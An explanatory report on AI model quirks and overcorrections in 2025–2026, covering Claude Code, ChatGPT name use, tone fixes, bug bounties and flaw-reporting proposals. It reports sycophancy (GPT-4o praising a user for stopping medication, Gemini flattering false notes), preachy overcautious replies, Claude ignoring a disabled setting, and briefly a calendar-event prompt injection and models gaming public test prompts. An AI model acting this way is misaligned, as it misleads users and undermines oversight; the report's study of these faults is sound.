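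Nolan also cited tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. All three rates are worrying, but differences of one or two points between models are poor evidence that Claude Code had deteriorated in March.

Automated work carries a greater risk than interactive use, where a person can correct Claude when it forgets something. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated pipeline, the error may stay hidden until three tasks later.

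### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. Besides having more employees use the public version, it announced several changes to how it works:

- Code Review will be able to read additional repositories, as Opus 4.7 did in the test on the caching bug.
- Every change to Claude Code's system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, and engineers will continue to test the effect of individual lines.
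- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model. The word limits were a response to Opus 4.7's long answers, but they also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- Any change that might make Claude less intelligent will have a longer trial period and a gradual release.
- A new account on X, @ClaudeDevs, will explain product decisions, with the same updates on GitHub.

Gradual release is probably the most useful of these against a fault like the caching bug. Anthropic could have compared cache misses and complaints between users with and without the change during the same week, which would have removed much of the normal variation. It would have helped less with the effort setting, because Anthropic heard those complaints early but spent a month trying to persuade users to choose a different setting before relenting.

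There is little public evidence that Anthropic has become faster at detecting problems since then. It withdrew the word limits after four days, but its engineers were already searching for faults, so this doesn't show how quickly they would notice the next one if they weren't already looking. Anthropic's promises also include no target for how soon it should find or announce a problem.

Complaints about hidden changes continued after the postmortem. InfoQ reported that Claude Code was passing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expected, which they could see only in detailed logs. A user who gets a poor result and doesn't know that Haiku produced it will probably blame the model they selected. Still, handing simple work to a cheaper model can be sensible, and InfoQ did not establish that quality fell.

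## ChatGPT's use of names and other corrections that went too far

Anthropic made Claude Code's work slightly worse by adding word limits to shorten its answers. In autumn 2026, OpenAI also overcorrected a much more trivial habit, ChatGPT's repeated use of people's names.

In September some users complained that ChatGPT was starting nearly every reply with their name, so OpenAI told the model to use names less often. After the release of GPT-6.2 in late November, users began to report the opposite problem. *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a user who wrote on X that ChatGPT knew their name but had not used it in six conversations. People on Reddit had noticed the same thing. On 8 December Keverenge reported that OpenAI was rolling out a fix. Justin Bleuel of OpenAI thanked the X user and wrote that "we, admittedly, overcorrected!"

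GPT-6.2 was already reaching users on 24 November, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026), so the repair took about two weeks. The earlier correction is harder to date because OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for mid-August to the end of October do not mention names. OpenAI has not explained why the habit appeared. The company had been making ChatGPT more personal since at least May, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), but there is no evidence that this caused the habit.

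When some users asked ChatGPT why it was avoiding their names, it replied that it had instructions not to use them unless asked. Models can invent such explanations, so these replies are weak evidence on their own. Bleuel confirmed that there had been an instruction but described a milder one. In a case posted to a Reddit forum for people with AI partners, ChatGPT used generic pet names, apparently in place of the user's preferred nickname, even though it remembered the nickname.

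### Why "less often" can become "never"

An instruction to use names less often doesn't specify how much less. A model that goes from 90 names per 100 replies to 80 has complied, and so has one that stops using names completely. An engineer adjusts the wording until the current model's answers look right, so the wording suits how strictly that model follows instructions. If a later Claude model had followed Askell's deliberately overstated ban on filler phrases to the letter, it would have gone further than she intended.

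This may be what happened with GPT-6.2, but Bleuel said only that OpenAI had given the instruction to "the previous model". OpenAI may instead have corrected the habit in training and left the instruction in place, so the two corrections added up. That could happen by accident if the company trained GPT-6.2 on answers the previous model had written under the instruction. The invented figures below show how often the user's name would appear in 100 replies.

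| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 12 |
| New model that obeys more strictly | 90 | 1 |
| New model that has lost the habit in training | 12 | 1.6 |

In the last row, the instruction reduces name use by the same proportion as it did in the old model. Users could hardly tell the two new models apart, but they need different repairs. An engineer can find out which model they have by deleting the instruction and rerunning the same prompts. If the rate rises to 90, the model still needs an instruction, but one with a clearer target. If the rate is only 12, the engineer can leave the instruction out.

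### A target range and a two-sided alarm

Suppose the company decides that names should appear in 5% to 15% of replies. Every day it randomly samples 1,000 replies to users whose names ChatGPT knows and counts how many contain the user's name. The table compares an alarm that has only an upper limit with one that has an upper and a lower limit.

| Period | Replies with the name | Alarm above 150 only | Alarm below 50 or above 150 |
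|---|---|---|---|
| September, before the instruction | 900 | Sounds | Sounds |
| October, with the instruction | 120 | Silent | Silent |
| Late November, new model | 10 | Silent | Sounds |

A team responding to the September complaints would naturally think of setting an upper limit, but with that alone, November would look like a complete success. An alarm with both an upper and a lower limit would go off on the new model's first day. It would rarely go off by mistake in October, because at a true rate of 12% the daily count would usually fall between about 100 and 140. The company could also run the count on replayed conversations before releasing the model.

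One user's experience is much less informative. Six conversations in a row without a name would happen by chance once in 64 times if ChatGPT were meant to use a name in half of all conversations, and about a quarter of the time if it were meant to use one in a fifth of them.

The average rate can also mislead. A rate of 10% could mean that everyone sees their name in one reply in ten, or that a tenth of users see it in every reply and the rest never do. The second pattern would be within the target range but still produce both kinds of complaint. So the company should also count how many people see their name in more than half of their replies, and how many never see it in, say, 20 conversations.

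Where the name appears also matters. In *Stop using my personal name*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that ChatGPT had started putting the name from their billing account into code and documents. This is more serious than using the name in a greeting, which is at worst irritating, because a document may reach people who were never supposed to see the name. ChatGPT should almost never put a user's name in code or documents unless the user asks.

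A model can't easily follow an instruction to use names in 10% of replies, because it writes one reply at a time and normally can't count what it wrote in other people's conversations. A rule such as "at most once per conversation, usually in a greeting" is easier to follow. Engineers can then use the daily count to check whether the rule produces the intended rate.

A company could start by setting ranges for the habits it has just corrected, since those are the ones it has deliberately pushed in one direction. Setting a range for every habit would take a lot of work, and many of the limits would be arbitrary.

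### Corrections that affected something else

Checking for too much or too little of one behavior won't catch a correction that changes a different behavior. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe such a case. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent reasoning on its Standard and Light settings because users seemed to prefer faster answers. It also accidentally shortened reasoning on the Extended setting, which people choose when they want the model to take longer. OpenAI restored the Extended setting's reasoning time on 4 February and explained the mistake.

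In June 2025, OpenAI caught a side effect much sooner. It had updated its o4-mini model to improve the length of its answers, and its automated monitoring detected an increase in "content flags". The company began rolling back the update less than a week after releasing it. OpenAI was already counting these flags, so it didn't have to predict that changing the length of answers would affect them.

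### Other complaints about tone in 2026

OpenAI has often announced a fix for ChatGPT's tone without explaining the cause. The dates below show when OpenAI announced a fix or, if it didn't announce one, when people complained.

| Date in 2026 | Complaint | Cause confirmed by OpenAI | Fix confirmed by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Preachy or overbearing replies | No | Yes, a new model |
| 16 March | Teasers at the end of replies | No | Yes, a model update |
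| August | Unprompted swearing | No | No |
| September | Names in nearly every reply | No | Yes, an instruction |
| 8 December | No names at all | Yes, an overcorrection | Yes |

The March release, GPT-5.3 Instant, replaced GPT-5.2 Instant as ChatGPT's most-used model. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledged that the older model could be "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics. For example, when a user asked for help with the trajectory of a long archery shot, the older model began with a long explanation of what it would not do. OpenAI also admitted that the model's tone could feel "cringe" because it made unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions, and promised fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." According to 9to5Mac, ChatGPT's formulaic replies had become a source of memes.

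OpenAI's own examples suggest that removing a phrase is easier than removing the habit behind it. When a user asked "why can't i find love in san francisco", the old model began by assuring them that they were not broken. The new model, which OpenAI praised for going straight to the answer, still said in its first sentence that there was usually nothing wrong with people who struggle to date there, and later added that this was "Not a personal failure."

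The next complaint was about phrasing that had already appeared in the same announcement. In its baseball example, both models ended with an offer that began "If you want, I can also". Thirteen days later, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", citing "If you want…" as an example. OpenAI had said in the announcement that problems of tone "don't always show up in benchmarks".

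OpenAI had also adjusted the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant twice earlier in the year. On 22 January it changed the system prompt to make the model more conversational, and on 10 February it updated the model to be "more measured and grounded". The second change may not have been a correction of the first, since a reply can be both conversational and measured, and OpenAI published no measurements of either. In June it also made GPT-5.5 Instant, by then the default, more conversational, as Mirchandani (2026) reported in *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*.

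The swearing began about two months after that. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* reports that ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's actions while the writer was chatting with it about a television series. He had said things like "God damn", but nothing stronger. Colleagues had seen similar replies, and he quickly found two Reddit threads about them. ChatGPT may have been trying to match his casual tone and sworn more strongly than he had, but this is a guess. OpenAI's release notes through the end of October mention neither a cause nor a fix.

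### People who preferred the old behavior

The people who complained about names in September may not be the ones who complained in November. Some users like seeing their name and others don't, so almost any rate of use will annoy somebody, and satisfied users have no reason to post. A rise in complaints after a change therefore shows that some people disliked the change, but not whether more people disliked the old behavior. Here, OpenAI settled the question by admitting that it had gone too far.

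People can like a model despite its annoying habits. The complaints about names were probably about GPT-5.6, since it was ChatGPT's main chat model in September. But when OpenAI announced in November that it would retire GPT-5.6, Blake reported that fans were mourning it and calling GPT-6.2 inferior.

GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI had rolled back for flattery in 2025, had similarly loyal users. Fortune (2026) reported in February that they were protesting its retirement, partly because they found GPT-5.2 cold. They attributed some of this coldness to new guardrails that OpenAI had added to detect possible health concerns and discourage social relationships with the model. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used GPT-4o every day, but Fortune estimated that this could be about 100,000 people.

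Some of these users are more than annoyed. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT. Replika, a companionship app, abruptly removed erotic roleplay in February 2023 after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about minors. ChatGPT became colder and less sycophantic when OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025. The researchers classified the mood and main emotion of posts from the 30 days before and after each update, and looked for expressions of loss and mentions of mental health.

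| | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about attachment-related loss that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". The mental-health terms included "depressed" and "suicide". The percentages in the last row apply only to posts that expressed this kind of loss, so they do not mean that 15% of ChatGPT users were in distress.

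De Freitas cautioned that the study measured language and made no clinical assessments, and that people who post on Reddit are not typical users. Who was posting may also have changed after the updates. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts in the month before an update, 200 of them negative. If the next month has the same number and mix of posts, plus 194 angry ones from newcomers, the negative share rises from 20% to 33% even though none of the regulars has changed their mind.

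GPT-5 brought other changes, including a system that switched between models automatically, and some of the negative posts may have been about them. Those changes would not explain why people wrote about ChatGPT as if they had lost someone. The reaction was stronger among Replika users, which fits the app's focus on intimate relationships. But OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, while Replika's change was sudden, so the advance notice may also have softened the reaction to GPT-5.

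De Freitas is concerned that attachment to an AI leaves people vulnerable to a company's decisions, though he does not consider the attachment harmful in itself. That vulnerability is a reason to give people notice of a change in personality, even when the change corrects a real fault. OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement from ChatGPT only 15 days in advance, but later gave users of its o3 model 90 days. When GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, paying users could keep the previous model for three months, according to Axios. A longer overlap gives people time to prepare for the loss and lets the company hear objections while the old model is still available.

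### Personal settings or a better default

If users want different things, developers can let them choose. ChatGPT has settings for traits such as warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, VentureBeat listed eight preset personalities, including "professional", "candid" and "quirky". But the person whose billing name kept appearing in documents had looked for a way to stop this and couldn't find one.

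Most people never change a setting, as Anthropic found when it tried to persuade Claude Code users to choose a higher effort level, so the default matters more to them than the option to change it. Suppose that, of 100 users, 50 want ChatGPT to use their name occasionally, 30 want it often and 20 never want it. A default of occasional use suits 50 of them. If the one in ten of the others who care most find the setting and change it, five more people are satisfied and 45 are still annoyed.

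Settings also make testing harder. Eight personalities combined with three levels each of warmth, enthusiasm and emoji use would make 216 versions of ChatGPT, and a fault might appear in only a few of them. A fault might also spread from one setting to others, as the goblins probably did from the "Nerdy" personality.

A setting for how often ChatGPT uses a person's name would still be worth having, because people know what they want and a wrong choice does little harm. It could offer "often", "occasionally" and "never", with "occasionally" as the default. Flattery is less suitable for a setting. A user may reasonably ask for a warmer tone, but even someone who chooses the warmest one needs to be told if their business plan has a serious flaw.

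## Bug bounties, public issue trackers and incident reports

A company can offer a setting to control an AI system's habit only if it knows the habit bothers people. Users can report the habit privately through a feedback form, or more formally through bug bounties, public issue trackers, or the databases and authorities that collect reports of AI incidents. Of these formal routes, only issue trackers readily accept complaints about annoying but harmless behavior, and they don't pay people for reporting it.

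### What the bounties pay for

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in 2023, excluded the content of a model's answers unless it also affected security. The company's reason, as quoted by TechTarget, was that model safety issues are "not individual, discrete bugs".

In March 2026, OpenAI added a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not security vulnerabilities. OpenAI (2026) lists three main areas: harmful actions by agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. Reports that an attacker's text can hijack an agent qualify only if the attack works at least half the time. Most other reports about agents must show "plausible and material harm". The top reward is $7,500, for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues submitted with recommended remedies, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

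The rules let OpenAI pay for other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "discrete remediation steps". Had the program existed in April 2025, GPT-4o's flattery might have qualified when it praised a user for stopping his medication. ChatGPT's habit of starting nearly every reply with the user's name would not have qualified, although anyone could reproduce it. The rules also exclude jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) that merely produce rude language.

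Google opened a separate bounty for its AI products in October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that it pays up to $20,000 for a serious flaw, or $30,000 with bonuses. Qualifying flaws include theft of private data and "rogue actions", such as a poisoned calendar event that makes Gemini open someone's smart shutters. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope, though Google wants to hear about them. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* explains that Google directs complaints about content to its product feedback channel. Complaints about Gemini insulting itself would have gone there too.

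Anthropic's safety bounty is the narrowest. In 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a system meant to block help with weapons of mass destruction (Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). A universal jailbreak defeats a model's safeguards across many topics. The reward has since risen to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, and participants need relevant experience and must sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic also runs an ordinary security bounty.

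| Company | Main target of its AI or safety bounty | Top reward | Annoying but harmless behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Abuse and harmful actions by agents | $7,500 | Does not qualify |
| Google | Attacks that work through an AI product | $30,000 | Goes to product feedback |
| Anthropic | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Does not qualify |

No public record shows any of the three companies paying for a report of a nuisance behavior.

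### One demonstration and one finder

Security flaws suit a bounty because a single demonstration can prove that a flaw exists. If a researcher shows that a calendar event can open the shutters, Google's engineers can send the same event, repair the software and test it again. Only the first researcher to report the flaw gets the money, so the company doesn't pay repeatedly for the same information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reserves its $25,000 prize for the first person to succeed, and Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude problems the company already knows about.

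The first report of a verbal tic is often the least useful. It may be a single screenshot, which isn't enough to tell a new habit from chance, and thousands of other people may have seen the same phrase that week. Rare habits would also fail a 50% rule like OpenAI's. GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator in about one reply in 2,800, so a tester could easily repeat ordinary requests a thousand times without seeing it.

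There is usually no agreement on how often the behavior should occur either, as the opposite complaints about ChatGPT's use of names show. A bounty team would have to decide how much is too much before deciding whether to pay.

One example of a nuisance can be enough to show a fault if a written rule says the behavior should never occur. Claude Code, for instance, can add the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the description of a code change, and a setting turns this off. *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) found several reports of the model writing the line itself when the setting was off. If companies published more such rules, users could report more nuisances as ordinary bugs.

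### What a payable report would need

For most habits, a report worth paying for would need a measured rate, a comparison with another model, and a set of prompts that the company can run itself. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) shows that one person can afford this. Parikh sends the same fixed, public prompts to dozens of models and publishes every answer. His chat model tests cost a median of three cents per model, and his coding agent tests cost about two dollars per configuration.

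In one test of agreement, he asked 45 models about 20 harmless choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. He asked each question in a neutral form and in a form that sought agreement ("Luna is the better choice, right?"). Adding "right?" made some models agree up to 32 percentage points more often and others up to 32 points less often. Within each company's series, the effect moved from positive to negative as newer models came out, going from +7 to −32 points for Claude.

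Parikh describes this as growing resistance to bids for agreement. It could also be an overcorrection, since the word "right?" gives no information about which name suits the cat, and an unbiased model would score about zero. Testing only the newest Claude would have shown the resistance but not the change of direction, so reporters need a comparison model.

Suppose someone wants to report that a new model says "You're absolutely right!" when the user hasn't made a claim. They write 50 prompts that give an instruction or answer a question, and run each ten times on the new model and ten times on its predecessor.

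| | Replies | Replies with the phrase | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 500 | 10 | 2% |
| New model | 500 | 150 | 30% |

If the 500 replies were independent, the margin of error on the 30% would be about four points. But replies to the same prompt tend to be similar. If all ten replies to each prompt were identical, the reporter would have only 50 independent observations, and the margin would be about 13 points. That is still precise enough to show an increase, but one reply to each of 500 different prompts would have given a better estimate for the same price.

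A reporter hoping for a reward could also compare 2,000 phrases and submit whichever had increased most. Even if none had really changed, about 100 would pass a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate. The company should repeat the count on new prompts before paying. Taking those prompts from ordinary use would also show whether the habit affects many people or appears only in response to the reporter's questions.

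Behaviors without a fixed wording take more work because someone has to judge each answer. In another of Parikh's tests, AI judges looked for signs of how a model yields to pressure or resists it, and he compared their labels with a person's. Agreement was between 0.80 and 0.87 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) on most of the labels behind his findings, but 0.54 on one. A report about flattery would need a similar check to qualify for a bounty.

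A nuisance behavior can also depend on the harness. When a user insisted on something that a project's own documentation contradicted, Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the conflict in three of six replies in Google's coding tool and in all six in another tool, OpenCode. These samples are tiny, but a report that named only the model could lead engineers to look for the cause in the model when it is in the harness.

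The company could then pay the first person to submit a sound measurement, even if many others had noticed the habit earlier. This would avoid having to decide who found it first, but it would not give the company a reason to spend money on a harmless phrase, and none of the three has offered to.

### "You're absolutely right!"

Users of Claude Code could already complain about its behavior in public without measuring it. In July 2025, one user opened an issue on the product's GitHub page, where anyone can report a problem or add to an existing report. Claude had asked whether to delete some code, the user had typed "Yes please", and Claude had replied "You're absolutely right!" As Jadhav points out, an instruction can't be right or wrong, so the phrase had become filler.

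The complaint spread quickly. The Register covered it on 13 August, and a Hacker News thread linking to the issue reached 773 points, according to a copy on Frontpage. *Claude said I'm absolutely right!* (yoavf, 2025), published on 4 September, is the code for a website that counted how often the phrase appeared in the developer's own sessions. Jadhav has heard that someone sold mugs, but he calls this hearsay.

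These numbers show that many people recognized the habit, but they don't measure how common it was. Someone may upvote a Hacker News post because they find the phrase funny. The website counted how many times Claude used the phrase each day, so the total would double if the site's owner worked twice as long. The site also usefully kept a separate count of plain "right", which would show whether Claude was merely dropping the "absolutely".

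Anthropic responded by adding an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to avoid excessive praise "such as 'You're absolutely right' or similar phrases", as a copy in *Claude Code System Prompt* shows. It also released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, 60 to 90 days after the complaint, and said the model's training had targeted sycophancy. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) compares the instructions before and after that release and finds that Anthropic had removed or softened many workarounds for the previous model. The copy that bans the phrase is undated, so the ban may have been a stopgap before Sonnet 4.5 or a precaution after it.

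Jadhav says he can show that people were complaining about other words by the new year, but not that the new model ended the habit. One commenter on Hacker News was sure that Anthropic had known about the phrase all along, because Claude's account on X had used it as its first post. That joke shows that Anthropic had noticed the habit, but the company may not have considered it a fault.

Removing the phrase also did not remove sycophancy. In May 2026 Willison quoted an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Someone who used Claude only for programming would have had little reason to complain about sycophancy on either topic.

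Users reported the next tic on the same tracker sooner. Ten days after Opus 4.7 was released in April 2026, a user wrote that it overused "load-bearing", an engineering term for something that supports weight. One user counted the word 12 times per 10,000 words of the model's text, compared with 0.5 for Opus 4.6. Jadhav considers one person's count a weak basis for the exact ratio but does not doubt the increase. Users still complained about the word in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the early report did not lead to a quick fix.

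Many users had put their own bans in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads. Jadhav says the model ignores them. That is probably too strong, because bans in Anthropic's and OpenAI's own prompts reduced other tics, and users whose bans worked had less reason to post.

Complaints on a tracker for Claude Code also normally reach only Anthropic, but people on Hacker News described similar praise from Gemini and ChatGPT. One user gave Gemini invented medical notes for a healthy patient, and it warned of hidden disease while complimenting the note-taking. When the user objected, Gemini agreed that the patient was extremely healthy and called the objection very insightful.

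### A standard report for AI flaws

In March 2025 a group of 34 authors proposed a system that would send one report to every company concerned. Their paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, drew on practice in software security. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarize its reasons:

- Flaws often transfer. If one model has a fault, similar models may have it too, yet researchers who report it often tell only one developer.
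- Researchers risk legal trouble, because terms of service may forbid the automated data collection that testing requires.
- Many companies offer only an email address, which does not let a researcher stay anonymous and follow the repair.

In a talk the following month, *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, Longpre (2025) added that AI systems have too many possible flaws and too wide a reach for companies' own teams to cover alone.

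The proposal has four parts: a standard AI Flaw Report, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, bounties for a wider range of flaws, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports on. The report form has fields for the system and its version, the time, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw and any policy it violates. For flaws in a model's answers, the proposal also recommends stating how often the bad answer appears for relevant prompts.

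Nuisance behaviors would fit this form well. Someone reporting flattery could cite OpenAI's Model Spec and state how often the flattery occurs. In the most delicate part of the process, the proposed center would delay publishing some flaws so that attackers could not exploit them before a repair. Nuisance reports could skip this delay, because knowing that Claude overuses the word "load-bearing" does not help an attacker.

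Adoption since then has been partial at best. OpenAI's 2026 bounty accepts some flaws that are not security vulnerabilities, as the proposal recommended, and its 50% rule is a crude measure of frequency. Google has kept alignment issues out of its bounty. The bounty platform HackerOne endorsed the proposal in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* (Cohen and Sherrets), but HackerOne staff had helped write the proposal, so this is weak evidence of wider support. None of the three companies appears to have adopted the standard form, and there is no public sign of a center that routes reports between them.

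### Why the law does not count annoyances

Incident databases and reporting laws focus on harm. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, accepts events in which an AI system allegedly harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and providers of systems it classes as high-risk, to report "serious incidents". These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

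California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a higher threshold for reporting. Developers of frontier models must normally report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These incidents are of four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Members of the public can also use the state's reporting channel, but only for the same kinds of incident.

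Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has decided to stop taking his heart medication, and it replies "You're absolutely right!"

| Channel | He ignores the reply | He stops and ends up in intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Possibly, as a near miss | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No | Probably, if the reply contributed and the developer has a reporting duty |
| California's SB 53 | No | No |

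If he had asked the chatbot to rename a file and received the same reply, no row would contain even a "possibly". A million such replies would not change this, because both laws apply according to how much harm a particular event caused and do not add up small irritations.

A database can include incidents that fall outside its own definition. The OECD's database has an entry on Instinct's unapproved email, but the same entry also covers the assistant's privacy fault. Such databases depend largely on news coverage, which the email alone might never have attracted.

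### The case for a lighter log

There are good reasons to keep nuisances out of these systems. If OpenAI received 5,000 reports of irritating habits a week, a tiny number for a product of ChatGPT's size, reading them at ten minutes each would take 833 hours, or a full week's work for about 21 people. An authority with a small staff could miss a report about a man in intensive care among thousands about pet names and swearing. Legal deadlines would also push companies to spend time documenting irritating habits instead of fixing them.

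These arguments count against investigating every complaint, but much less against keeping a public list. A lighter log could have one entry per habit, combine duplicates automatically and set no deadline. Most of an entry for "load-bearing" could come from what users have already published:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behavior | Overuse of "load-bearing" as a metaphor |
| First public report | 26 April 2026 |
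| Models | Opus 4.7; users also report it in Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 |
| Measured rate | 12 per 10,000 words, against 0.5 in Opus 4.6 (one user's count) |
| Prompts for repeating the count | Needed |
| Developer's status | To be supplied by Anthropic |

Volunteers can also use the empty fields to decide what to measure next. Outsiders could fill some of them by replaying public conversations. People who receive unwanted email from agents would have a place to look for the operator.

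Anthropic already publishes a changelog for Claude Code that lists software fixes by date, so adding a section for the model's known habits would take little work. But the changelog never mentioned the fix for the caching bug, so a log that only the developer can edit may omit the most embarrassing entries. It would be safer to let outsiders open entries and have the developer add measurements and a status to each.

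A log would have its own biases, because programmers would probably write most of the entries and people who have read about a tic will notice it more often. Developers might also train a model to avoid the listed phrase without fixing the habit behind it. Parikh warns that fixed public prompts can end up in training data, and recommends using new ones alongside them. The log's maintainers could publish half of the test prompts and keep the rest private. A model that had learned only to pass the public half would then show the tic more often on the private half.
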